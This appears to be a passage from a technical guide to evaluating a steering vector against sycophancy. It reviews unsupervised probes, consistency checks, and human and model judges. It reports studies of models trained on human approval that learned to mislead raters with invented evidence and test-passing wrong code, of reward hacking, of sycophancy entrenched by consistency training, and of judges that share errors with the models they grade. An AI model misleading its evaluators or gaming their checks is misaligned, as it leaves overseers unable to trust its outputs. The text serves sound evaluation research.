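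A salient feature is a property of the text that the model represents strongly, whether or not it matters to the question. To test the effect of such features, Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and picked one of the two at random to change. When the prompt said a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to the solution lowered accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing its tense lowered it by less than 2.

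Naturally occurring features caused larger errors. In one test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness, even though the prompt asked about correctness. The only exceptions combined many probes found by looking for the main directions of variation in the activations. Those methods made a similar mistake on online comments, where most methods responded to toxicity at least as much as to the sexual content they were supposed to detect.

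The developer's research plans probably have salient features too. A user may sound confident, mention a famous laboratory or describe one plan in more detail. A short arithmetic question has none of these features, so the developer could follow this experiment's design and add them at random to questions with known answers. If the vector's effect shrinks when users sound more confident, the original easy cases left out a feature that weakens the effect.

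The second problem is unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of computer commands, some safe and some malicious, and varied the share of safe ones in the training data. When 99% or 100% were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75 AUROC at distinguishing malicious commands from safe ones, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. The balance didn't affect this probe because the researchers trained it only on the number comparisons. On the smaller 8B model, however, it scored 0.67, while contrast-consistent search reached 0.75 with balanced data.

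Salient features also partly explain these figures. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) note that features such as answer length led to low scores even with balanced data. In a separate test on mathematics, two kinds of probe trained without labels did worse when every training solution was correct, but just as well or better when every solution was wrong. The effect of imbalance is therefore hard to predict.

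The third problem is questions with no settled answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with claims about political values, such as what a government ought to do. A good method would give correct solutions a high truth score, incorrect solutions a low one, and political claims something in between. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the mathematics half, where about 50% means that a method was roughly as confident about political values as about mathematics. Several methods distinguished correct from incorrect solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but the mathematics half accounted for less than 60% of the variation for every method without access to true labels on the task. One of these methods marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

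For a steering vector, this is a reason to include some questions that have no answer in the test. If steering makes the model pick a side more firmly on those questions as well, its confidence about research plans means little. Knowing which research questions have no clear answer would be even better, but the developer often can't tell.

Combining methods, or adding labelled easy cases to unlabelled hard ones, helped in some tests but was not reliable in any of the three situations. Canavan and colleagues could see these failures only because they had true labels for the hard cases. They warn that in real use a method could fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Their example is a system for detecting AI models that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Good results on a standard benchmark would reassure its users, and nothing would alert them when it stopped working.

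### Predicting the next level before looking

Easy cases are more informative when they span several levels of difficulty. The developer can then estimate the vector's effect at each level and see whether it changes as the questions get harder. The vector, layer and strength should stay the same throughout, and half the users at each level should be right.

Suppose there are three levels with known answers, each with 400 two-option questions, and the vector changes a quarter of the answers at every level. The results might look like this:

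| Level | Questions | Change in accuracy | Changed answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | School arithmetic | +20 points | 90% |
| 2 | University exams | +14 points | 78% |
| 3 | Problems that take a specialist a day | +7 points | 64% |
| 4 | Research plans | Trend predicts +0.7 | Trend predicts 51% |

The vector's effect falls by 6 or 7 points from each level to the next. A straight line through the first three results gives +0.7 points at level 4, so if the trend continues, the vector will have almost no benefit for research plans. The average over the first three levels, +13.7 points, doesn't show this decline. The standard error for each level is about 2.4 points, so the 95% margin on the average is less than 3 points, and the average alone would make the vector look like a clear success.

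The vector changes just as many answers at each level, but the last column shows that a smaller share of the changes are corrections at higher levels. By level 4, a changed answer is about as likely to be a new mistake as a correction. The developer can count the changed answers on research plans without any labels, and so needs the trend only to estimate the share of corrections. The formula c(2p − 1) then gives the change in accuracy.

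The developer should write down a prediction for each level before seeing the results. A straight line through the results at levels 1 and 2 predicts +8 at level 3, and the actual result is +7. This is better evidence for the trend than a line fitted to all three results afterwards, since some simple curve will fit almost any three numbers. If the result had been −10, the developer would have learned that the trend can't be trusted, before relying on it for research plans.

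But 400 questions per level makes this a weak test. Random error could produce a result between about −4 and +20 at level 3. With 1,600 questions per level, that range would narrow to between +2 and +14. The prediction for level 4 is also uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly −7 to +8 points. That range assumes the line stays straight, so the true uncertainty is larger. The trend shows that +13.7 is a poor estimate of the vector's effect on research plans, though it can't show that the vector is useless there.

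A falling effect can also be an illusion caused by bad labels, which are more common on harder questions. If a share e of the labels on two-option questions are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the model's answers, then

measured accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e = e + A(1 − 2e)

where A is the true accuracy. The measured change is therefore the true change multiplied by 1 − 2e. If the vector really added 20 points at every level, error rates of 0%, 15% and 32.5% would produce the results +20, +14 and +7. The developer would see exactly the same decline, even though the vector worked equally well throughout. Before trusting the trend, it is worth having a second group of experts label some of the level 3 questions independently, or choosing questions whose answers can be confirmed by experiment or by a computer.

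The starting accuracy can also distort the trend. If the unsteered model already gets 95% of the arithmetic questions right, the vector can add at most 5 points there, and its effect might seem to grow with difficulty only because harder questions leave more room for improvement. The developer should report the accuracy before steering at each level, along with how many wrong answers the vector corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

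The order of the levels depends on the measure of difficulty. Human and model difficulty often differ, so the developer could sort the labelled questions both by how long specialists need and by how often other models fail. If the effect stays at about +14 across the first ordering but falls from +20 to +7 across the second, then it varies with difficulty for models, and the prediction for research plans depends on where they fall on that scale. The developer should also fix the levels before testing the vector, so that the results can't influence which questions count as hard.

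A steady trend can end abruptly. Poulis and colleagues found that their probes began to fail on counting tasks as soon as the lists had three cities, one more than the shortcut could handle. Closely spaced difficulty levels are more likely to reveal such a break, particularly near the top of the scale.

The best final level would be research questions that experiments have since settled, like the pairs of ideas that Wen and colleagues used. Those pairs are hard for people, but their labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. The experiments must be too recent for their results to be in the model's training data, because recalling a result is easier than predicting it. If the developer predicts +0.7 for this level and finds +12, the vector works better on hard cases than the trend suggested. If the result is close to zero, the developer has a good reason not to use the vector for choosing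 research plans, however well it works on arithmetic.

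## Checking answers against each other for consistency

Settled research questions are rare, so the developer will still have many pairs of plans where nobody knows which will work better. Consistency checks can catch some mistakes on these pairs by finding sets of answers that can't all be right. If one user gets the answer that plan A will work better than plan B, and another user gets the reverse, one of those answers must be wrong. Unlike agreement between repeated samples, these checks compare answers to different questions whose true answers must fit together.

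In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) start from a relation P between questions that people can verify. If the questions satisfy P, the true answers must satisfy a relation Q, even though those answers are unknown. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one.

### Relations that true answers must satisfy

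Suppose a user favours plan A, and the developer asks the model about plan A and two rival plans, B and C. The invented answers below break two relations before steering and two different ones afterwards.

| Relation | What the developer asks | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Chance that A beats B, and chance that it doesn't | 80% + 20% = 100% | 35% + 40% = 75% |
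| Paraphrase | "Will A beat B?" and "Will A get better results than B?" | 80% and 55% | 35% and 35% |
| Transitivity | The better plan in each pair | A over B, B over C, A over C | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| Sum to one | Chance that each plan is the best of the three | 60% + 40% + 25% = 125% | 30% + 45% + 25% = 100% |

Steering fixes the paraphrase and sum-to-one failures but creates two new ones. The chance that A beats B and the chance that it doesn't now add up to 75%, so at least one of the two answers is off by 12.5 points or more, whatever the correct probability is. The choices between pairs also form a cycle, which no ranking of the three plans could produce. A model that chose by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so the developer can compare the observed rate with that baseline.

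To test a steering vector meant to stop a model from siding with mistaken users, the most useful check is to reverse the user's opinion and leave the plans unchanged. The model should choose the same plan both times. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe sycophancy as a failure of this kind of invariance, which nobody can detect by reading replies one at a time. A model that always agrees with the user will switch plans when the opinion is reversed. A steered model that always contradicts the user will also switch, so the check catches this overcorrection without any labels. The user's opinion may be evidence, so a small shift in the model's stated probability can be reasonable. But if the model's choice of plan changes, one of the two choices is wrong.

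Consistency checks can also test an edit when nobody knows which specific answers it should produce. For example, a model might be edited to treat Obama and Trudeau as compatriots. If it still answers that Obama is American, that Trudeau is Canadian, and that neither is a citizen of both countries, its answers contradict the edit, regardless of which country the two men were supposed to share.

### Violations in chess and forecasting

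Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. People can't tell whether its evaluation of a position is correct, but they can tell when two positions must have the same evaluation. For example, swapping the White and Black pieces and the player to move gives an equivalent position. If a player has only one legal move, the evaluation should also stay the same after that move.

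The chess engine Leela rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). It should give a position and its mirror image the same rating, and the rating should not change after a forced move or a move that Leela recommends. In tests on 400,000 positions from a database of games, the two ratings differed by more than 0.25 for 0.01% of mirrored positions, 0.05% of forced moves and 0.2% of recommended moves. In one case, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended.

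Increasing search eightfold reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. On artificial positions without pawns, an algorithm that searched for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. Testing randomly chosen research plans could likewise miss rare but serious mistakes, even if the violation rate is low.

Language models were much less consistent when they forecast future events. Fluri and colleagues checked negation, paraphrase and two further relations. Monotonicity concerns quantities that can move only one way, such as the men's 100-metre world record. Bayes' rule requires that P(A | B)P(B) = P(B | A)P(A). The table gives the share of question sets with a violation above 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1:

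| Relation | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, prompted to answer the opposite question too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness in the replies explained less than a fifth of the strong paraphrase violations. Both models are long out of date, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The last column is still useful, because a prompt that nearly eliminated negation violations didn't reduce the others. Bayes' rule violations rose only from 30 to 35 out of 51 question sets, too small a difference to show that the prompt made them more common.

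### Whether consistency tracks accuracy

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, compared consistency with accuracy on events that happened after the models' training data ended. They tested forecasters built on eight language models against ten relations. Their measure of a violation is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the profit is

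V = −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the threshold for counting a violation. The steered model's 35% and 40% give about 0.065.

For accuracy, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), so lower is better. A positive correlation between violations and Brier scores therefore means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate:

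| Relation | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A)P(B \| A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How well consistency predicts accuracy depends heavily on which relation is checked. On the news questions, forecasters with more negation violations tended to be slightly more accurate. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the overall correlation to stronger models being both more consistent and more accurate. They also left out forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time.

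A correlation across models doesn't show what happens when someone makes a single model more consistent. Researchers tested this by adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts on related questions to remove the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from their inconsistencies. The forecasts became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other relations reliably improved. A forecaster can even pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to everything. Steering one model resembles this adjustment more than it resembles a comparison between models, so the correlation of 0.92 is a poor guide to whether a steering vector that increases consistency also improves accuracy.

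### A probe that needs no labels

Contrast-consistent search applies the negation relation to activations instead of answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turn each question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" (x⁺) and one ending in "No" (x⁻), and record the model's activation for each. They subtract the average activation of each group, to stop the probe from simply detecting the last word. A linear probe then converts each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimises the average of

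L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

The probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues put incorrectly answered questions in the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell by 9.5 points, but the probe's didn't fall. Checking for consistency can therefore sometimes recover information missing from the model's answers.

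However, a probe for falsehood can score as well as a probe for truth. Suppose a probe gives the true text 0.9 and the false one 0.1. Its loss is 0 + 0.1², or 0.01. Reversing the signs of the probe's weights and its constant term replaces every p with 1 − p, so the true text now gets 0.1 and the false one 0.9, but the loss is still 0.01. Burns and his co-authors used the test labels to decide whether a high output meant "true" or "false".

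One proposal is to use conjunctions to tell, without labels, whether a set of answers is correct or exactly reversed. "X and Y" is true only if both parts are true, so if half of all statements are true and the pairs are random, about a quarter of the conjunctions will be true. Most relations can't reveal a reversal in this way. For example, a transitive ranking of research plans is still transitive when reversed.

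Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, whether or not it relates to truth. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms of the loss zero. Suppose every question is "Is plan A better?" and h is 1 when the user favours plan A. Then a probe that tracks only the user's opinion has zero loss, although the steering vector should stop the model from following that opinion.

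The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many probes identified the random word perfectly. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. They note that the probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched, but either way the probes missed the intended property.

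Adding more logical relations might rule out "Banana" and "Shed", but Farquhar and his co-authors doubt that this would isolate the model's knowledge. Representing what many different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and those beliefs can be consistent too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises separate clusters of activations to remove distracting features. But the strongest remaining feature may still not be knowledge, and no method dealt reliably with salient features in the stress tests by Canavan and colleagues.

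The normalisation also causes a problem specific to steering, because a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation at one layer and subtracting the averages removes it. If the developer fits a new probe at that layer, the result will be the same with and without steering. Only probes at later layers could detect an effect.

### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looks for a whole set of labels that makes sense to the model. Its score is

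U = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others. The second part penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps changes that raise the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

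On school mathematics, this method gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for training on correct labels and 67.0% for contrast-consistent search. It also worked on a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts has a male author. People were right 60% of the time, while the trained model reached about 80%, as it did when trained on correct labels. This is encouraging for judging research plans, which people also do badly.

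But the method finds only concepts already salient to the model. When the "better" poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. If the method were used to judge research plans, the most coherent set of labels might reflect which plan is more fashionable. The penalty for contradictions wouldn't prevent this, because in the experiments it mainly stopped the search from giving every example the same label.

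If the developer uses such labels to score the steering vector, they should come from the unsteered model, since labels from the steered model could share its mistakes. Even then, they rest on the assumption that the pretrained model is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this kind succeed under that assumption, but nobody can test it on research plans without some of the missing answers.

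### An intervention that makes a model consistently wrong

Suppose experiments later show that plan A is the best of four, followed by B, C and D. Before this is known, the developer asks the model which plan is better in each of the six pairs, once with a user who favours the first plan and once with a user who favours the second. The unsteered model always agrees with the user. The steering vector stops this, but makes the model choose whichever plan has the longer description. D has the longest description, followed by C, A and B.

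| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with contradictory answers | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Correct answers | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The steered model is right only about A and B. Its choices are still transitive, because the lengths have a definite order. The choices also don't depend on the user's opinion or on how the developer words the question. All these checks would show an improvement, even though accuracy falls from 50% to 17%.

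The developer can work out what consistency reveals about accuracy in general. If a share v of the pairs have contradictory answers, each of those pairs contains exactly one correct answer. In every other pair, the two answers are both right or both wrong. So

v/2 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − v/2

Before steering, v is 1 and accuracy must be exactly 50%. After steering removes the contradictions, v is 0 and accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%. If steering instead raises v from 0.1 to 0.6, the highest possible accuracy falls from 95% to 70%.

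A new contradiction doesn't prove that steering did harm, since both answers may have been wrong before. Let s be the share of newly contradictory pairs that the unsteered model got right. Accuracy on those pairs changes from s to one half, so it falls if s is above one half. On pairs that steering makes consistent, accuracy changes from one half to s′, the share that the steered model gets right, so it rises if s′ is above one half.

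These two calculations mirror each other, but the developer has better evidence for s than for s′. The value of s depends on the unsteered model, which may have a good record on similar questions, while s′ depends on whatever rule the steered model now follows, which the developer is trying to find out. A new contradiction also proves that at least one of the steered model's answers is wrong, but its answers can be consistent and still be wrong. New inconsistency is therefore reasonable evidence of damage, while restored consistency is only weak evidence of a fix.

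### Training on the consistency score

In their 2026 paper, Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models to be consistent. One version of their proposal maximises

(ordinary training objective) + λ × (average of φ)

where φ is 0 if the answers to related questions fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that it is often easier to specify how answers should relate than to specify each answer. For example, training a model on a new fact would also teach it to reject statements that contradict the fact. They accept that a model could satisfy φ with useless answers, such as ones too cautious to contradict each other. This is one reason they keep the ordinary objective.

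In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such training methods on 108 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs. Sycophancy usually got worse, falling in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method. The sycophantic models had learned from examples in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems, and they went on to confirm incorrect answers.

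Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens erratic behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour, including the habit of always agreeing. They also prove that when a method generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, a bad behaviour becomes more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and rarer if they are less likely to. But selection didn't fully explain their experimental results, because much of the reduction in other bad behaviours also appeared when they trained each model on its own answers without selection.

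Training on a consistency score also makes the score less useful as a check. Suppose half of all candidate vectors work, and 90% of the working vectors pass the consistency checks, compared with 30% of the others. A pass then raises the probability that a vector works from 50% to 75%. Now suppose the developer adjusts every candidate to improve its score, until 99% of the working vectors and 95% of the others pass. A pass now raises the probability only to 51%. Choosing the layer or strength with the best consistency score also weakens the check, but less so.

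The developer can reduce this problem by leaving some relations out of the tuning. In the forecasting experiments, adjusting forecasts to satisfy one relation didn't reliably improve the others, so a relation left out of the tuning can still expose a superficial fix. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having an adversary write new checks that it expects the model to fail. To test the vector that favoured long descriptions, an adversary could pad the shorter description with irrelevant detail and see whether the model's choice changed.

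## Human raters and model judges

The developer can also have a person or another language model judge the steered model's replies. Many steering scores already depend on such judges, including the one that combines grades for concept, instruction and fluency. A judge can check school arithmetic by working out the answer, but can't check a research plan that way, so the verdict on a plan depends on how plausible, confident and well argued it seems.

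*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that human evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. Steering can change all three without changing whether the reply is right. Suppose the unsteered model writes "Plan A will probably work better", and the steered model writes "Plan B is stronger, because three similar projects succeeded last year". Even if the model invented the three projects, the steered reply will seem better supported to anyone who doesn't look them up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that only checking reveals whether an answer that looks sourced really is.

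### Training on human approval

Human approval can rise while correctness stays the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, when they trained two small models to please human raters. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually trains a reward model to predict people's ratings, then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. For programs, the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

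They then asked 35 people to judge answers about long stories and 10 students to judge programs. Raters had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and didn't know whether a reply came from the model before or after training. The researchers had the correct answers, so they could count the raters' mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong replies that raters approved |
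|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Each story question had two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain their errors. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. Models trained instead on correctness misled raters far less often.

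Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that flaws in the training caused much of this effect. The reward model never saw the story, and the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. As a result, the language model could only learn to sound right. They reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In a reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that such cuts are common in practice, and that they withheld the story because real raters don't have time to check long documents.

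This makes the experiment weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and their criticism doesn't explain away the finding that raters approved more wrong answers once those answers became more convincing. The result for programs is less clear, because a tight length limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

The flaws also make the experiment more like judging research plans, because a reward model without access to the story is in much the same position as a judge who can't run the experiments. A developer who tries many steering strengths and keeps the one that raters like best also selects for approval, although much less strongly than training does.

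### How persuasive models have become

Those were small models, and current ones are more persuasive than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations in which an AI system or a person tried to change someone's mind or, in one experiment, get them to donate. AI systems shifted opinions on British policy by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

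The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from volume. They wrote 294 words per message on average, while debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across 13 conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

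These people were forming opinions, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes, so trained raters might do better. Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later, but that doesn't help a rater who judges straight away. If a steering vector makes replies longer and adds claims, approval could rise even if the model gets no better at choosing between plans. The developer can at least measure length and count claims without labels.

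Raters' past experience with the model may also affect their judgments. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a helpful track record made AI advisers more persuasive but had no such effect for human advisers. A rater who has just watched the steered model get its arithmetic right may therefore be a worse judge of its advice on research plans.

### Replacing people with a model judge

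Model judges are cheaper than human raters and can read thousands of replies, but a well-written argument can mislead them too. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to change their answers when a user's objection contained more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Casually confident objections were the most persuasive, and they changed both right and wrong answers.

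Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, tested how much the choice of judge affects an intervention. Their method turns steering vectors into weight edits. To build a vector for truthfulness, they collected 408 replies and had a judge label each one truthful or hallucinated. They did this once with the model QwQ-32B and once with Claude Opus 4.6, and the two judges agreed on 342 replies, or 83.8%. They then edited Llama 3 8B and measured how often it gave a true answer a higher probability than a false one on a standard test, TruthfulQA:

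| Judge that labelled the replies | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Average score on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6% | 66.3% |

The edit gained 12.8 points when one judge labelled the data used to build the vector and 10.3 when the other did, so its success didn't depend on one judge's quirks. But the final scores came from a test with known answers, and the developer has no such test for research plans.

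If the developer used these judges to score the results, their disagreements would matter more. QwQ labelled 55 replies truthful that Claude labelled hallucinated, while the reverse happened only 11 times. Overall, QwQ labelled 67.9% of the replies truthful and Claude 57.1%. That 10.8-point gap, on the same replies, is about as large as the gain from the edit. The judges agreed on 83.8% of the replies, but two judges labelling at random at those rates would agree 52.5% of the time.

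Swapping judges is more reassuring when the target is visible in the reply. Ye and colleagues scored their steered replies with a Qwen judge, then rescored them all with a larger Gemma model, and the main pattern held. Either judge could detect that a reply was full of emoji, but could not have determined from the reply alone whether plan B works.

### Mistakes that judges share with the models they grade

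A model judge may approve a wrong answer because it would have given the same answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason. Some judges also greatly overestimated the accuracy of models from their own provider.

Suppose a model gets 60% of two-option questions right, and a judge that answers the questions itself gets 80% right. The judge approves the model's answer whenever the two agree. If their mistakes are unrelated, the judge approves 56% of the answers, which is close to the true 60%. But suppose the judge gets every question right that the model gets right, and only half of the others. It is still right 80% of the time, but now it approves 80% of the answers, 20 points more than the model got right.

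Shared mistakes may become more common as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar errors, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another type of automatic grader. Correlated errors also limit the value of adding more judges, as with the nine models that were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that if several models share a mistake that is internally consistent, no contradiction will reveal it.

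A judge can also pass a validation test even if its scores don't depend on the answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and a confidence score based only on the difficulty of the question. The score was almost perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.83, even though it was the same for every answer to a given question. If steering changed a right answer to a wrong one, a judge like this would give both the same score. The developer should therefore test a judge on right and wrong answers to the same questions before relying on it.

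### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, a formula can recover the true share of correct replies. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of correct replies it approves, and f its specificity, the share of incorrect replies it rejects. (This is a different meaning of specificity from the one used for interventions.) If a share t of the replies are correct, the judge's approval rate is

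q = st + (1 − f)(1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = (q + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose approval rises from 60% to 70% after steering:

| | Approval q | Sensitivity s | Specificity f | True rate t |
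|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 50% |
| After steering, judge equally reliable | 70% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 67% |
| After steering, wrong replies more convincing | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

The last two rows have the same approval rate, but steering raised the true rate by 17 points in one and left it unchanged in the other. The drop in f is realistic, since f fell from about 0.70 to 0.52 after training for the student raters who judged programs. The developer therefore can't measure s and f on the unsteered model and reuse them for the steered one.

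Measuring them separately takes many labels. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 replies from each model, and the developer estimates s and f from 100 correct and 100 incorrect replies per model. Even with these 400 labels, the 17-point gain in the second row of the table would have a 95% margin of error of about 14 points.

Reusing the same error rates across models can be worse than making no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts of a Mistral judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with s + f − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma's replies and 0.38 for Qwen's. The formula divides by this quantity, so small errors in it can have a very large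 effect. Correcting each model separately removed the false result but left a range from −64 to +53 points.

### Blind comparisons, debate and outside judges

Some remedies try to make the judge more reliable. One is a blind paired comparison, in which the judge sees a steered and an unsteered reply to the same question, in random order and without knowing which is which. Blinding keeps the judge from favouring the new version, and using the same question stops differences between questions from affecting the result.

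Blind pairwise comparison doesn't stop the judge from preferring the more persuasive reply. Wen and colleagues hid which model wrote each reply and trained one of their reward models on votes between pairs of replies. Training on that reward still raised the share of wrong answers that raters approved from 46.7% to 70.2%. The developer can reduce the problem by limiting both replies to the same length, which removed the AI's advantage in the persuasion experiments. Removing the arguments altogether would leave the judge to choose between "plan A" and "plan B" unaided.

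In a debate, two models defend opposite answers before a judge, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Akbir Khan and co-authors argued in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models lead to more truthful answers. Their questions were about the same kind of long stories, so the answer was in the text even though the judges couldn't read all of it. When the question is which research plan works better, a debater has no text to quote that would settle it.

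A developer who uses debate should have the same model argue both sides, with equal space, and then swap the sides. If the steered model argued against the unsteered one, the result might only show which is more persuasive. But a debate between copies of one model can't expose a flaw that the model doesn't recognise.

A judge from another model family is worth using because it is easy to add and less likely to favour the steered model's style, but it may still share the steered model's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring the error rates of each pair of model and judge against known answers, which again requires labels.

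### Combining a judge with a few expert labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to measure how far the judge's approval rate is from the truth. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a verdict is 1 for a reply marked correct and 0 otherwise, and

estimated true rate = q − average of (judge's verdict − expert's label)

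Suppose the judge approves 70% of 1,000 steered replies. Experts then label another 100 steered replies, chosen at random. The judge approves 70 of these 100, but the experts find only 50 of the 100 correct. The judge therefore overestimates by 20 points, and the corrected estimate of the share of correct replies is 70 − 20 = 50%. This works for any kind of mistake the judge makes, including those caused by the steering, because the experts label the steered model's own replies.

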